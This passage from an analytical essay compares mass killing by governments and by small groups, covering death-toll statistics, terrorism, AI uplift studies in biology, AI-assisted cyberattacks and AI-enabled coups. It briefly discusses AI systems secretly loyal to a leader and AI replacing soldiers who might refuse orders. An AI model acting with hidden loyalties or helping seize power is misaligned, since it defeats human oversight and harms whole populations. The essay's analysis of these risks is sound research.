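| Power law, threshold of 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

September 11 was unlikely under all of these curves, but not an outlier. The data were not enough to determine which curve was right. The log-normal, which the 2007 paper had rejected, fitted these data about as well as the power law.

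Other statisticians doubted that the intervals were wide enough. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. In two of six tests, intervals meant to contain that probability 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time. In one of these two, the method tended to make the tail too heavy.

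The method also assumes that attacks are independent and that the process behind them doesn't change. White (2013), in a comment on the same paper, uses assassinations of American presidents to show how this can mislead. No president had been assassinated before 1865, so a forecaster in 1864 would have predicted no assassinations over the next forty years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 who extrapolated from those forty years would have expected about five in the rest of the century, and there was one.

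Clauset and Woodard also estimated a 19% to 46% chance of another attack as large as September 11 between 2012 and 2021, assuming about 2,000 deadly attacks a year worldwide. No attack that large occurred. The closest was the Camp Speicher massacre, which killed about 1,700 people. The Global Terrorism Database, which they didn't use, lists about 10,600 attacks a year for the 2010s. If half of those were deadly, the forecast should have been more like 40% to 80%. The absence of such an attack is mild evidence for the thinner tails.

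They also concede that their data contain only the attacks that nobody prevented. Their estimates cover the risk that remained despite police work and whatever difficulty attackers had in getting weapons, and would not hold if either changed.

### The size of wars and massacres

Wars have a much heavier tail. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that a is about 0.67 for conflicts that killed more than 25,000 people, which is well inside the range where the mean is infinite. They then cap the curve at the world's population, which makes the mean finite. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, the capped curve gives an average of 37 million deaths, compared with 18 million in the historical data.

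Cirillo and Taleb tested this by deleting up to a tenth of the conflicts at random, 100,000 times, and *a* stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the trials. They also let each toll vary between the lowest and highest published estimates. These tests handle random error well, but not the one-sided exaggeration that Dulić found in Rummel's sources. Cirillo and Taleb say that the toll of 13 million attributed to the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high. The capped average also depends on extending the curve to the death of everyone on Earth, although no conflict in the data killed more than 19% of humanity.

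However, more recent wars give similar values. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, estimated values between 0.54 and 0.64 from three modern datasets. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, report 0.53 for large wars between states since 1823, and a thinner tail for civil wars. They think the tails differ because very large civil wars tend to become less intense from one year to the next, whereas wars between states can keep growing. These values describe battle deaths, so they are only indirect evidence about state killing, but governments have often killed civilians under cover of war.

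Fewer studies cover massacres. Scharpf, Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting the Risk of Extreme Massacres in Syria*, report that killings of civilians followed a power law in 24 of 49 conflicts. For Bosnia, a was 0.84. After removing the Srebrenica massacre from the data, they estimated a 49% chance (interval 25% to 73%) of at least one massacre of 6,000 or more civilians there between 1990 and 1995. Other heavy-tailed curves also fitted the Bosnian data.

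Rummel's fifteen largest killers allow a rough estimate of the exponent a for whole regimes. The standard method expresses each death toll as a multiple of a threshold, here 1 million deaths, and divides the number of cases by the sum of the logarithms of these multiples. This gives a value of about 0.8, plus or minus 0.2. Using the lower estimates for the Soviet and Chinese tolls raises it only to about 0.9.

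An error of 0.2 has a large effect on the mean. If no regime can kill more than 8 billion people, the expected toll of a regime that kills at least a million is about 9 million when a is 1.0, 20 million when a is 0.8, and 53 million when a is 0.6. Rummel's fifteen regimes averaged 10 million deaths, near the bottom of that range.

The terrorism studies count single attacks, whereas the war studies count whole wars, so their results don't show that killing by states has a heavier tail by nature. According to *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019), a is about 0.5 to 0.7 for whole wars but about 1.5 for the individual events within a war. Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, found values clustering around 1.5 for events in 273 conflicts and for attacks by 60 terrorist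 organisations. Abdou and Johnson (2026), in *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, describe a theory that predicts a value near 1.5 for armed groups that keep merging and splitting, whatever cause they fight for.

Islamic State counts as one case if the unit is an organisation and as thousands if the unit is an attack. A fair comparison would use the same unit for states and terrorists, which published comparisons rarely do.

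### Disasters that leave no historians

An extinction-level attack would leave nobody to study the history before it. If 100 planets each had a 1% chance of such an attack per century, and another 100 each had a 50% chance, about 99 of the first group and 50 of the second would still have historians after a century. The historians in both groups would find that no such attack had ever happened on their planet.

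Philosophers disagree about whether the historians can learn anything from being alive. About two-thirds of them live on the safer planets, so a historian who reasons as a random member of the whole group should think they are probably on one. Others argue that historians could not have observed anything other than their own survival, so they should conclude nothing from it. The same problem arises for a nuclear war that kills everyone, so it doesn't favour either side in the comparison between states and small groups. It also matters less for smaller disasters. An attack that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it, so the absence of one from history is ordinary evidence that such attacks are rare.

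This evidence is weak even if we accept all of it. If an event hasn't happened in 126 years, its annual probability could be as high as about 2.4% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would have a 90% chance of happening within the next century. And for most of those years, no small group had the means to attempt such an event.

Past events set a minimum for what is possible. A government can kill tens of millions of people within a few years using railways, rifles and hunger, and a non-state group can kill about 3,000 in a morning. History also gives usable frequencies for common events, such as attacks that kill ten people or new episodes of mass killing. But it sets no maximum for deaths caused by states or by non-state groups, so it doesn't fix the ratio of their expected deaths. If small groups had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a billion people, that would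 add 10,000 expected deaths a year, about the yearly average from terrorism since 1970. There would still be a 99.9% chance that a century of records contained no such attack.

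## Would AI change how many people small groups can kill?

Terrorist attacks have killed a little under 10,000 people a year since 1970, and the deadliest killed about 3,000. These figures are a good guide to the future only if whatever kept them low still works once attackers have advanced AI. Killing a great many people requires intent, skill, materials, usually an organisation, and enough secrecy to avoid being stopped by the police. AI could help with some of these much more than with others.

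### Why attacks have killed so few people

Gwern's essay *Terrorism Is Not Effective* argues that most terrorists aren't trying to kill as many people as possible. In a database of more than 19,000 attacks, only 35% injured anyone. Killers working alone with hardly any preparation have killed dozens of people, more than most attacks by groups with money and years to plan. The essay infers that terrorists are either remarkably incompetent or want something else more. The legal scholar Philip Bobbitt thinks they want publicity, which favours spectacular methods over effective ones. Gwern doubts this, because a long run of anonymous killings would frighten people more, and finds it more likely that members enjoy planning elaborate attacks with their friends and wouldn't enjoy the dull, solitary work of an effective campaign.

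CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* offers another explanation: terrorist groups are cautious. A failed experiment wastes scarce money and may lead the police to the group, so most groups stick to what works. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of attacks in the last decade. Groups also depend on popular support, and even Islamic State would not want an epidemic among its supporters.

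Gwern's argument is less reassuring than it seems, because if most terrorists weren't trying to kill many people, their low death tolls are weak evidence of how many a capable group could kill if it tried.

Lack of skill has also kept death tolls down. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. Practical experience seems to matter more than instructions, and many attackers get it in wars. At most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came home to join a plot, but those plots were more likely to kill someone than plots without returning fighters.

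The main barrier to nuclear terrorism is obtaining fissile material, which advice from an AI model does not provide. Kempkey and colleagues cite a National Academies report which found that a terrorist group would need a state to be complicit, fail in its controls or collapse.

A larger group has more skills, but every extra member might talk to the police. AI could ease this problem, because a model can answer follow-up questions as a human mentor would, without another person learning of the plot. The ability to answer such questions seems to be the most important difference between a chatbot and a manual.

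### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known exception to Gwern's argument. It had thousands of members, a fortune that press reports put at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a leader who preached the end of the world. It spent years trying to kill on a huge scale.

In March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000 (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*). The cult's sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto the year before had killed eight. Its attempts to use biological agents killed nobody.

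Sources disagree about how capable Aum was. CSIS mentions its numerous scientists and engineers, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues describe its expertise as limited. Both could be right, since a science degree doesn't teach anyone to produce weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group could do far more damage with AI guidance, which is plausible to the extent that Aum failed because of ignorance.

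But Aum also made mistakes that better advice might not have prevented. It prepared the Tokyo attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid. It is also hard for members of a cult built on obedience to one man to admit that an experiment has failed.

Aum is almost the only group that has had money and scientists and wanted to kill large numbers of people, so there are too few cases to estimate how often such groups fail. CSIS thinks the bigger danger now comes from cults and from people the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society at large and have no supporters to alienate.

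### Weapons of mass destruction

The gap between the death tolls of states and non-state attackers is even wider for these weapons than for killing in general. The figures below are rough, especially for Japan's biological attacks on China, where estimates range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand deaths.

| Weapon | Killed by states | Killed by non-state attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 110,000 to 210,000 in Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 0 |
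| Chemical | about 90,000 in the First World War, and thousands in later wars | 21 in Aum's two main attacks, and some in smaller attacks by others |
| Biological | tens of thousands or more in China | 5 in the American anthrax letters of 2001 |

Even excluding deaths from biological weapons, states killed at least 200,000 people. If non-state attackers killed 200, which is probably an overestimate, the ratio is 1,000 to 1, about three times the ratio for all killing in Rummel's original table.

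The table leaves out the gas chambers, in which Nazi Germany killed more than 2 million people. Those murders depended more on trains, guards and captive victims than on advanced chemistry, so a small group with perfect knowledge of the chemicals could not have done the same.

Small groups trying to kill many people mostly lack the materials for nuclear weapons, and the industry and organisation for chemical weapons. AI cannot easily supply any of these. A contagious disease spreads by itself, so skill is a larger part of what an attacker lacks, and AI could plausibly make the most difference for this kind of weapon.

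Motive matters for states too. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Few armies have wanted to use contagious diseases as weapons, partly because an epidemic can spread back to the country that started it.

The anthrax letters are hard to classify as a purely non-state attack because the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. The deadliest known biological attack by a non-state attacker in recent decades therefore probably relied on skills and materials from a government programme.

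### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey and colleagues use a simple model of the harm from catastrophic terrorism:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try to carry out a catastrophic attack. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is the harm a successful attempt causes.

In their paper, they ask whether more wars outside the great powers would increase this harm as AI improves. They judge that AI help with planning is likely to raise both attempts and success. They are less certain that attacks would become more severe, because an attacker still has to obtain materials and carry out the attack. They call a rise in severity a "realistic possibility", which means a 40% to 50% chance on the scale British intelligence analysts use.

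Skills brought back from war zones are highly likely to raise the success rate of attacks but unlikely to raise the number of attempts, since training doesn't give people a motive. Techniques can spread fast, as when drug cartels in Mexico went from 5 drone attacks in 2020 to 233 in 2022. So far only human skill has spread this way, and Kempkey and colleagues have not yet seen AI capabilities do the same. They are least confident about a third possibility, that AI could help separate groups work together.

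These judgements cover only the direction of each change and assume armed groups get access to capable AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also address severity, arguing that AI could let terrorists mount attacks on a scale that only states could manage before.

Suppose, with invented figures, that small groups attempt one mass killing every ten years, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that a success kills 10,000 people. A tenfold rise in any one of these three numbers would raise expected deaths tenfold, but each would affect the historical record differently.

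| Change | Expected deaths per year | Successful attacks per century | Chance of a century with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Ten times as many attempts | 200 | 2 | 14% |
| Ten times the success rate | 200 | 2 | 14% |
| Ten times the severity | 200 | 0.2 | 82% |
| All three | 20,000 | 20 | almost zero |

More frequent attempts or a higher success rate would probably appear in the record eventually, but an increase in the number of people each attack kills might not appear until the first disaster. Heavy tails cause the same difficulty.

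The factors also have limits and affect one another. A success rate of 30% can't rise tenfold. If AI persuades incompetent people to attempt attacks they would otherwise have thought impossible, the number of attempts rises but the average success rate falls.

How much deadlier terrorism would have to become to kill more people than governments do depends on which estimate of government killing is used. A tenfold increase over terrorism's average toll since 1970 would bring it to about 100,000 deaths a year. That is a nineteenth of the 1.9 million that Rummel attributes to governments in an average year before 1988. A hundredfold increase would reach about half his figure, and a thousandfold increase would be about five times his figure. But Uppsala's figure for governments since 1989 is roughly 27,000 deaths a year, which a tenfold increase would exceed. These comparisons assume that AI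 leaves killing by governments unchanged.

### Does AI help people do biology?

The best controlled study of practical work suggests a small effect, at least for beginners using 2025 models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models. Each participant worked alone over eight weeks on tasks resembling those involved in making a virus.

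Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group got further at most stages. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that people with AI did about 1.4 times as well on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people, made no difference or helped them a fair amount. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

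For biology tasks done on a computer, however, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as well as they could.

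These results are consistent if AI supplies knowledge much more readily than manual skill. Before the laboratory trial began, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. Yet access to such models did not help beginners finish the work in the trial.

Manual skill may not remain a barrier. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or exceeded experts on tasks that combine biology with software, and one model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which completed a standard procedure. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial are also more than a year old, and much stronger ones have been released since.

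AI companies' own assessments are mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published human trials. In one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53, and the smaller Sonnet 4 improved them by a factor of 1.70. A separate Anthropic laboratory trial found no evidence that AI helped, but it had only eight participants.

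In November 2026 the AI company Reflection tested whether its new model helped novices with planning more than an existing rival, Kimi K3, did. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as small and its results as not statistically significant, and the trial involved no laboratory work. Comparing each new model with the last can also miss a large cumulative increase. If every release helped 20% more than the one before, each comparison would look fairly harmless, but after ten releases the help would be about six times as great.

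Most of this research tests novices, but people with laboratory training may be the greater concern. They need less help and can tell when a model is wrong. Aum's scientists and the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters had such training. A small improvement in the abilities of a few trained people who want mass death could matter more than a large improvement for everyone else.

None of the trials shows anything close to a tenfold rise in the success of practical work, but they are too small and too unlike a real attack to rule out such a rise for later models or for experts.

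### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

AI is already helping real cyberattackers. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used tools built for authorised security testing, often with cheap open models. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

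The reported harm was mostly not lethal. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes some attacks that caused downtime and others that gave intruders a foothold inside a network. AI has raised the number of attempts and probably the number of successes, but a typical success kills nobody, so even a huge increase adds few expected deaths.

This could change if attackers turn to hospitals, water or electricity. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. The number of deaths would depend on how long services stayed down and whether the attackers wanted to kill many people. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals, though it will probably make those actors faster and more efficient.

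The autumn attacks are also hard to use as evidence when comparing states with small groups. Martin reports an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored hackers were using Artex, the most prominent of the tools.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

Building a nuclear bomb took an enormous industrial project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with common materials. Governments in that world might ban physics research or try to confiscate the materials, but it would take only a few people to destroy city after city.

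Bostrom uses the story to introduce the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which is that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it changes how it governs itself. He assumes that police can't reliably stop people in advance, that countries can't solve global problems together, and that human motives vary so widely that, among billions of people, a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

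The danger in such a world depends on how many people could make the weapon. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one person in 100 million would try to use it in any given year if they could. If only one in 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people could make it, and those people were no more murderous than anyone else, there would be one attempt every 125 years. If AI taught everyone the necessary skill, there would be 80 attempts a year, even with nobody's motives changed, and civilisation probably wouldn't last long.

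The assumption that few people want mass death seems sound, though how many do is a guess. Gwern points out that ordinary people can already kill dozens of others with little preparation, and very few do. Aum Shinrikyo shows that some people do want mass death.

The assumption that mass killing will become easy is weaker. Nuclear weapons still require materials that few people can get, and cyberattacks are easy but rarely kill. A contagious disease comes closest to the weapon Bostrom describes, but in Hong and colleagues' trial about 95% of novices with AI failed to finish a much safer set of tasks. Nobody has shown that AI will make mass killing easy for an average person. However, Bostrom's argument requires only one such technology to appear eventually, so its absence today is of limited reassurance.

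Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world towards "easy nukes" and warns against relying too much on stronger government to prevent it. The astronomer Milan Ćirković accepts that the hypothesis deserves serious discussion but suggests shrinking the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation. That could help with cults and extremist movements but would do less about an unnoticed solitary attacker.

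### AI for defence and policing

Governments also have access to AI, and CSIS expects it to help them spot suspicious purchases and travel, trace money and connect scattered records. Terrorists and police have adapted to each other before. When the Provisional IRA planted bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, the British developed ways of inspecting and disarming them remotely.

Rare crimes are hard to predict. Suppose a country of 60 million people contains 60 serious plotters, and an AI system identifies 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 59 plotters and 600,000 innocent people. Police could use the list to decide where to look next, but they couldn't arrest everyone on it, and watching everybody closely enough to shorten it would create other dangers.

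AI makes it easier both to break into computer systems and to fix their vulnerabilities. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. But an NCSC official thinks attackers have the advantage for now, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely (quoted in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

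Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a lasting advantage against critical infrastructure, where operators may leave software unpatched for years because the systems can't stop running. The advantage therefore comes partly from neglect, and governments could reduce it by paying for maintenance.

They also expect attackers to have the advantage with disease, because a pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure. Covid-19 supports this view. Scientists produced vaccines in record time, but more than 1.5 million people had died by the time mass vaccination began in December 2020. AI might speed up vaccine design, but testing and manufacturing would still take time. Cleaner indoor air and good protective equipment would help sooner, because they work against many diseases, including unidentified ones.

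## Would AI change how often and how far states kill?

Small groups that want to kill huge numbers of people mostly lack the skill and materials, but governments already have both. AI would therefore affect state killing mainly by changing how often rulers want to kill and whether anyone can stop them.

### Does unchecked power cause mass killing?

Rummel attributed democide to what he called the Power Principle: "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." He thought that the more freely a ruling elite can act on its whims, the more people it will murder. He considered power a necessary but not sufficient cause, which leads to murder when the elite fears or despises some group and an event such as a war or an attempted coup gives it an excuse. In a democracy, officials belong to parties, churches, unions and agencies with conflicting interests, so a plan to murder citizens would struggle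 to win support, and somebody who hated it could leak it to the press.

Harff replies that power makes mass killing possible but does not cause it. Saudi Arabia is one of the most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Sri Lanka was a democracy in 1989 when its government sent death squads after the JVP, a Marxist movement close to overthrowing the state. The squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people. Harff looks for causes in civil war, abrupt changes of power, rule by an ethnic minority, and ideologies that mark some people for exclusion.

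Saudi Arabia is a weaker counterexample than it seems. Rummel's *Democracy, Power, And Democide* distinguishes political power, which is how far authority is concentrated at the top, from totalitarian power, which also covers control over religion, business and private life. Rummel accepted that Saudi Arabia might score higher than the Soviet Union on political power, but he expected totalitarian power to predict killing best. Saudi Arabia is also an awkward case for Harff, because *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) classed it as a state with an exclusionary ideology, which gives it at least two of her risk factors. But it has not had a civil war or a collapse of government.

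Sri Lanka is a better counterexample to Rummel, but Harff's statistical model also failed to identify it as a likely case of mass killing.

### Statistical tests of both views

Rummel published several empirical tests of his thesis in 1997, although Harff wrote that, as far as she knew, he had never reported one. He compared 214 regimes, including all 141 that he believed had committed democide, and found a correlation of 0.50 between totalitarian power and the killing of a regime's own subjects, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The square of the power score fitted better than the score itself, so a step towards total control goes with a larger rise in killing near the top of the scale than near the bottom.

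Rummel's *The Social Field and Democide* accounts for 71% of the variation in total killing with six measures. This figure overstates the support for his theory. One of the measures concerns refugees, and people flee because of mass killing, so it is partly an effect of what he was trying to explain. His sample also overrepresents regimes that killed, which make up two-thirds of it but only a third of the 432 regimes he could have used. His measures account for only 17% of the variation in the share of their population that regimes killed each year. Power doesn't explain why the Khmer Rouge killed one person in 12 each year while the Chinese communists killed one in 952.

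Harff studied 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or politicide (the mass murder of a political group). She looked for conditions that distinguished those 35 from the rest a year before the killing began.

| Condition | Multiplies the odds of mass killing by |
|---|---|
| Autocracy | 3.50 |
| Earlier genocide or politicide | 3.39 |
| Little foreign trade | 2.58 |
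| Rulers from an ethnic minority | 2.56 |
| Exclusionary ideology | 2.55 |
| High level of past upheaval | 1.70 |

A country in crisis with none of these conditions had a 2.8% chance of mass killing, and one with all six had a 90% chance. Autocracy had the largest effect, and the evidence for it was statistically stronger than for ideology or minority rule. Harff's test therefore supports Rummel more than her criticism of him suggests, at least for countries already in crisis.

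The model classified about three-quarters of the cases correctly, but these were the same cases Harff had used to build it. *New Lessons Learned?* (Hazlett 2011) found that the model gave no usable forecast without adjustments, and cast doubt on two of its six conditions, earlier genocide and minority rule.

Krain (1997), in *State-Sponsored Mass Murder*, agrees with Harff. He found that civil war was the most consistent predictor of when mass killing starts, and that political openings such as civil war predicted it better than the concentration of power did.

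The most recent of these tests, by Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020), is harder to interpret. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* covers campaigns since 1946 to destroy or terrorise an ethnic, religious or political group. They conclude that regime type has no significant association with campaigns by governments. Yet in their results, the odds of a campaign are about a quarter as high for electoral democracies as for the most closed autocracies, a statistically significant difference. Their estimate for liberal democracies is so extreme that the data probably include no campaigns by these governments.

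Butcher and colleagues also reran an older study of 1949 to 1987 and found that communist rule multiplied the risk of democide by about 23 but had no significant link with politicide or with their own category of killing. So part of Rummel's evidence depends on his unusually broad definition of democide.

Together, the tests suggest that crises largely determine when governments kill, and that the type of government affects how many crises end in killing. In Harff's model, a country with a lot of past upheaval and little trade has an 11% chance of mass killing once it is in crisis. If it is also an autocracy, the chance is 30%.

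### The people rulers needed

In March 1920, a military unit seized Berlin and declared a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, head of the German government. The army's commanders would not fire on the rebels, so the elected ministers fled and called a general strike, which millions of workers joined. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and he gave up after four days.

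Kapp had soldiers but also needed officials and workers. Rulers have needed informers too. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million, together roughly one person in 60. Even that many did not stop about 70,000 people from marching through Leipzig in October 1989, when the security forces let them pass.

Refusal has often failed to stop killing, though. Major General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, so the party jailed him, and other officers led his troops in. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to shooting the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. About a dozen of some 500 men accepted at first, according to the historian Christopher Browning, and the battalion killed about 1,500 people.

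The evidence is only a few cases, but people seem more willing to disobey a usurper than an established government that orders them to kill a despised minority. If so, replacing soldiers and officials with AI may affect who gains power more than it affects whether a murderous government already in power carries out a massacre.

### Replacing soldiers, officials, workers and informers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation. Military robots could replace soldiers, and AI systems could do the work of a civil service. Once AI also did most productive work, a general strike would no longer deprive a usurper of money and goods. They also worry about AI systems that are loyal to a leader, openly or in secret, and about exclusive access to advanced AI. If a handful of people had the only models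 that could outdo human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, their opponents might not detect the plot.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview, describes three routes to power. Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build an armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his office. Kapp tried to subvert an existing army. Hitler dismantled the checks on his office in 1933, and the officials who had defied Kapp mostly went along with Hitler, whom the president had lawfully appointed chancellor.

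Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, and seizing a capital still takes soldiers. But if AI made coups easier, a known warning sign of mass killing would become more common. Butcher and colleagues found that each successful coup is associated with about four times the odds that a government will begin a campaign of targeted killing, after allowing for civil war and income. Killing might be less frequent after an AI-enabled coup, because a ruler nobody could resist would have less to fear. However, a sudden seizure of power by a few people would combine the concentrated power that worried Rummel with the upheaval that worried Harff.

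AI has already taken over some of the work that precedes killing. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that an army system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts checked each target independently. If the officers' account is right, people still made the final decision but had little time to object.

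Informers are probably the easiest to replace. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes government use of surveillance technology and AI to stamp out dissent in India during waves of student protests. Police identified some people by facial recognition and arrested them before they reached a rally, according to a Tech Policy Press report cited in *The global net* (Anna, 2026). The Delhi police also plan a network of facial recognition cameras and riot vans equipped with AI (McConvey, 2026, *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions*). India has no law specifically for facial recognition. A petition before the Delhi High Court challenges how police watched one protest (Kava and Karunakaran, *Explained*).

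These reports describe surveillance and arrests rather than killing. They matter here because a Stasi officer could read only a limited number of files, whereas AI could watch every camera in the United States at the falling cost Patel calculated.

Replacing staff with software would also weaken the safeguard that Rummel thought restrained democracies, because fewer of the people involved could tell the press. But it could strengthen restraint if developers trained AI systems to refuse illegal orders. A system that reliably refused would be a better check than the policemen at Józefów, though whoever controlled its training could train it to comply.

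### Control instead of killing

AI could also reduce state killing, most simply by alerting leaders to a famine they would stop if they knew about it. A system that estimated harvests from satellite images would not have depended on the false reports that reached Beijing in 1959, but it would help only if leaders wanted to end the hunger.

Surveillance might also replace killing. In 1937 and 1938, Stalin's police filled execution quotas partly because they could not tell who was disloyal. A government that can identify its few dangerous opponents has less reason to kill whole categories of people. It may also stop a revolt before it becomes a civil war, the most consistent trigger of mass killing. Dergacheva (2026), in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, calls the ability to suppress any protest the main danger of AI in authoritarian regimes,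 though that ability could look like an improvement to someone who counts only deaths.

Some evidence suggests that better information makes repression more selective. The political scientist Anita Gohdes found that the Syrian government's killings were more targeted in areas with internet access and more indiscriminate where access was limited. Xu Xu, another political scientist, found that digital surveillance led local governments in China to arrest more activists and provide fewer public services. Neither finding suggests that surveillance makes a regime less repressive overall.

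Xinjiang, in western China, is probably the clearest case of mass control with relatively few known killings. According to a leaked bulletin, a police data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the internment camps. Researchers estimate that the camps held a million people or more at their peak.

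*From Repression to Genocide* models mass killing as the end of a process in which a government first represses a group and takes away its rights, and tests the model on Harff's data. If the model is right, control may not remain a substitute for killing, and the Xinjiang camps could be an early stage of that process. But even if most governments that commit mass killing repress their victims first, most repressive governments may not go on to kill. Saudi Arabia, for example, has been repressive for decades without committing mass killing.

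The effect of surveillance probably depends on why a government kills. Surveillance could reduce killing by rulers who fear unknown enemies, but it would help rulers who want to eliminate a group find everyone in it. Harff attributes the largest death tolls, including those of Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge, to attempts to remake society according to an ideology. Surveillance might therefore prevent many smaller massacres but increase the share of the targeted group killed in the worst ones.

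Her model also allows a rough calculation of the trade-off. Suppose that a democracy with a lot of past upheaval and little trade has a 20% chance of a crisis in the next decade, and an 11% chance that a crisis leads to mass killing. The overall risk is 2.2%. If an AI-backed ruler then abolishes the democracy, the chance that a crisis leads to mass killing rises to 30%. Even if the ruler uses surveillance to halve the chance of a crisis to 10%, the overall risk rises to 3%. Surveillance would have to prevent almost two-thirds of crises to bring the risk back to 2.2%.

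### Regimes that last

A regime that controlled people without killing them would barely appear in death tolls, however long it lasted. The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* that the main danger of totalitarianism is its duration. Allied armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but the Soviet Union and China became milder largely because Stalin and Mao died and their successors were less willing to use terror. Caplan worried about technologies that could prevent such softening, such as longer lives for dictators and genetic screening against dissent. He also worried about a world government, since a totalitarian state with no freer neighbours would face no rivals and no embarrassing comparisons.

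Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He raised this to 25% if the number of countries fell to one and lowered it to 0.1% if the number did not fall. He admits that these numbers are guesses, and he made them before modern AI. The 250-fold gap between the two conditional estimates is more informative than the 5%, because it shows that he thought nearly all the risk came from the loss of independent countries.

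The essay on ideological fanaticism argues that such a regime could punish honest thinking without falling behind, though people sometimes hope otherwise. A fanatical regime can maintain or even improve its technology while its moral reflection and judgement decay, which the essay calls "differential intellectual regress". AI might make this easier if a regime could keep doing good engineering without many free-thinking engineers.

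To see how much a death toll could miss, suppose a regime rules a billion people for 500 years and never kills anyone. If people live to 70 on average, about 7 billion will be born under its rule. If the regime takes away 4% of the value of each life, the loss equals about 280 million whole lives, more than Rummel's 262 million. The 4% is invented, and people will disagree about whether such a comparison makes sense.

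### Do democracies belong in a class of their own?

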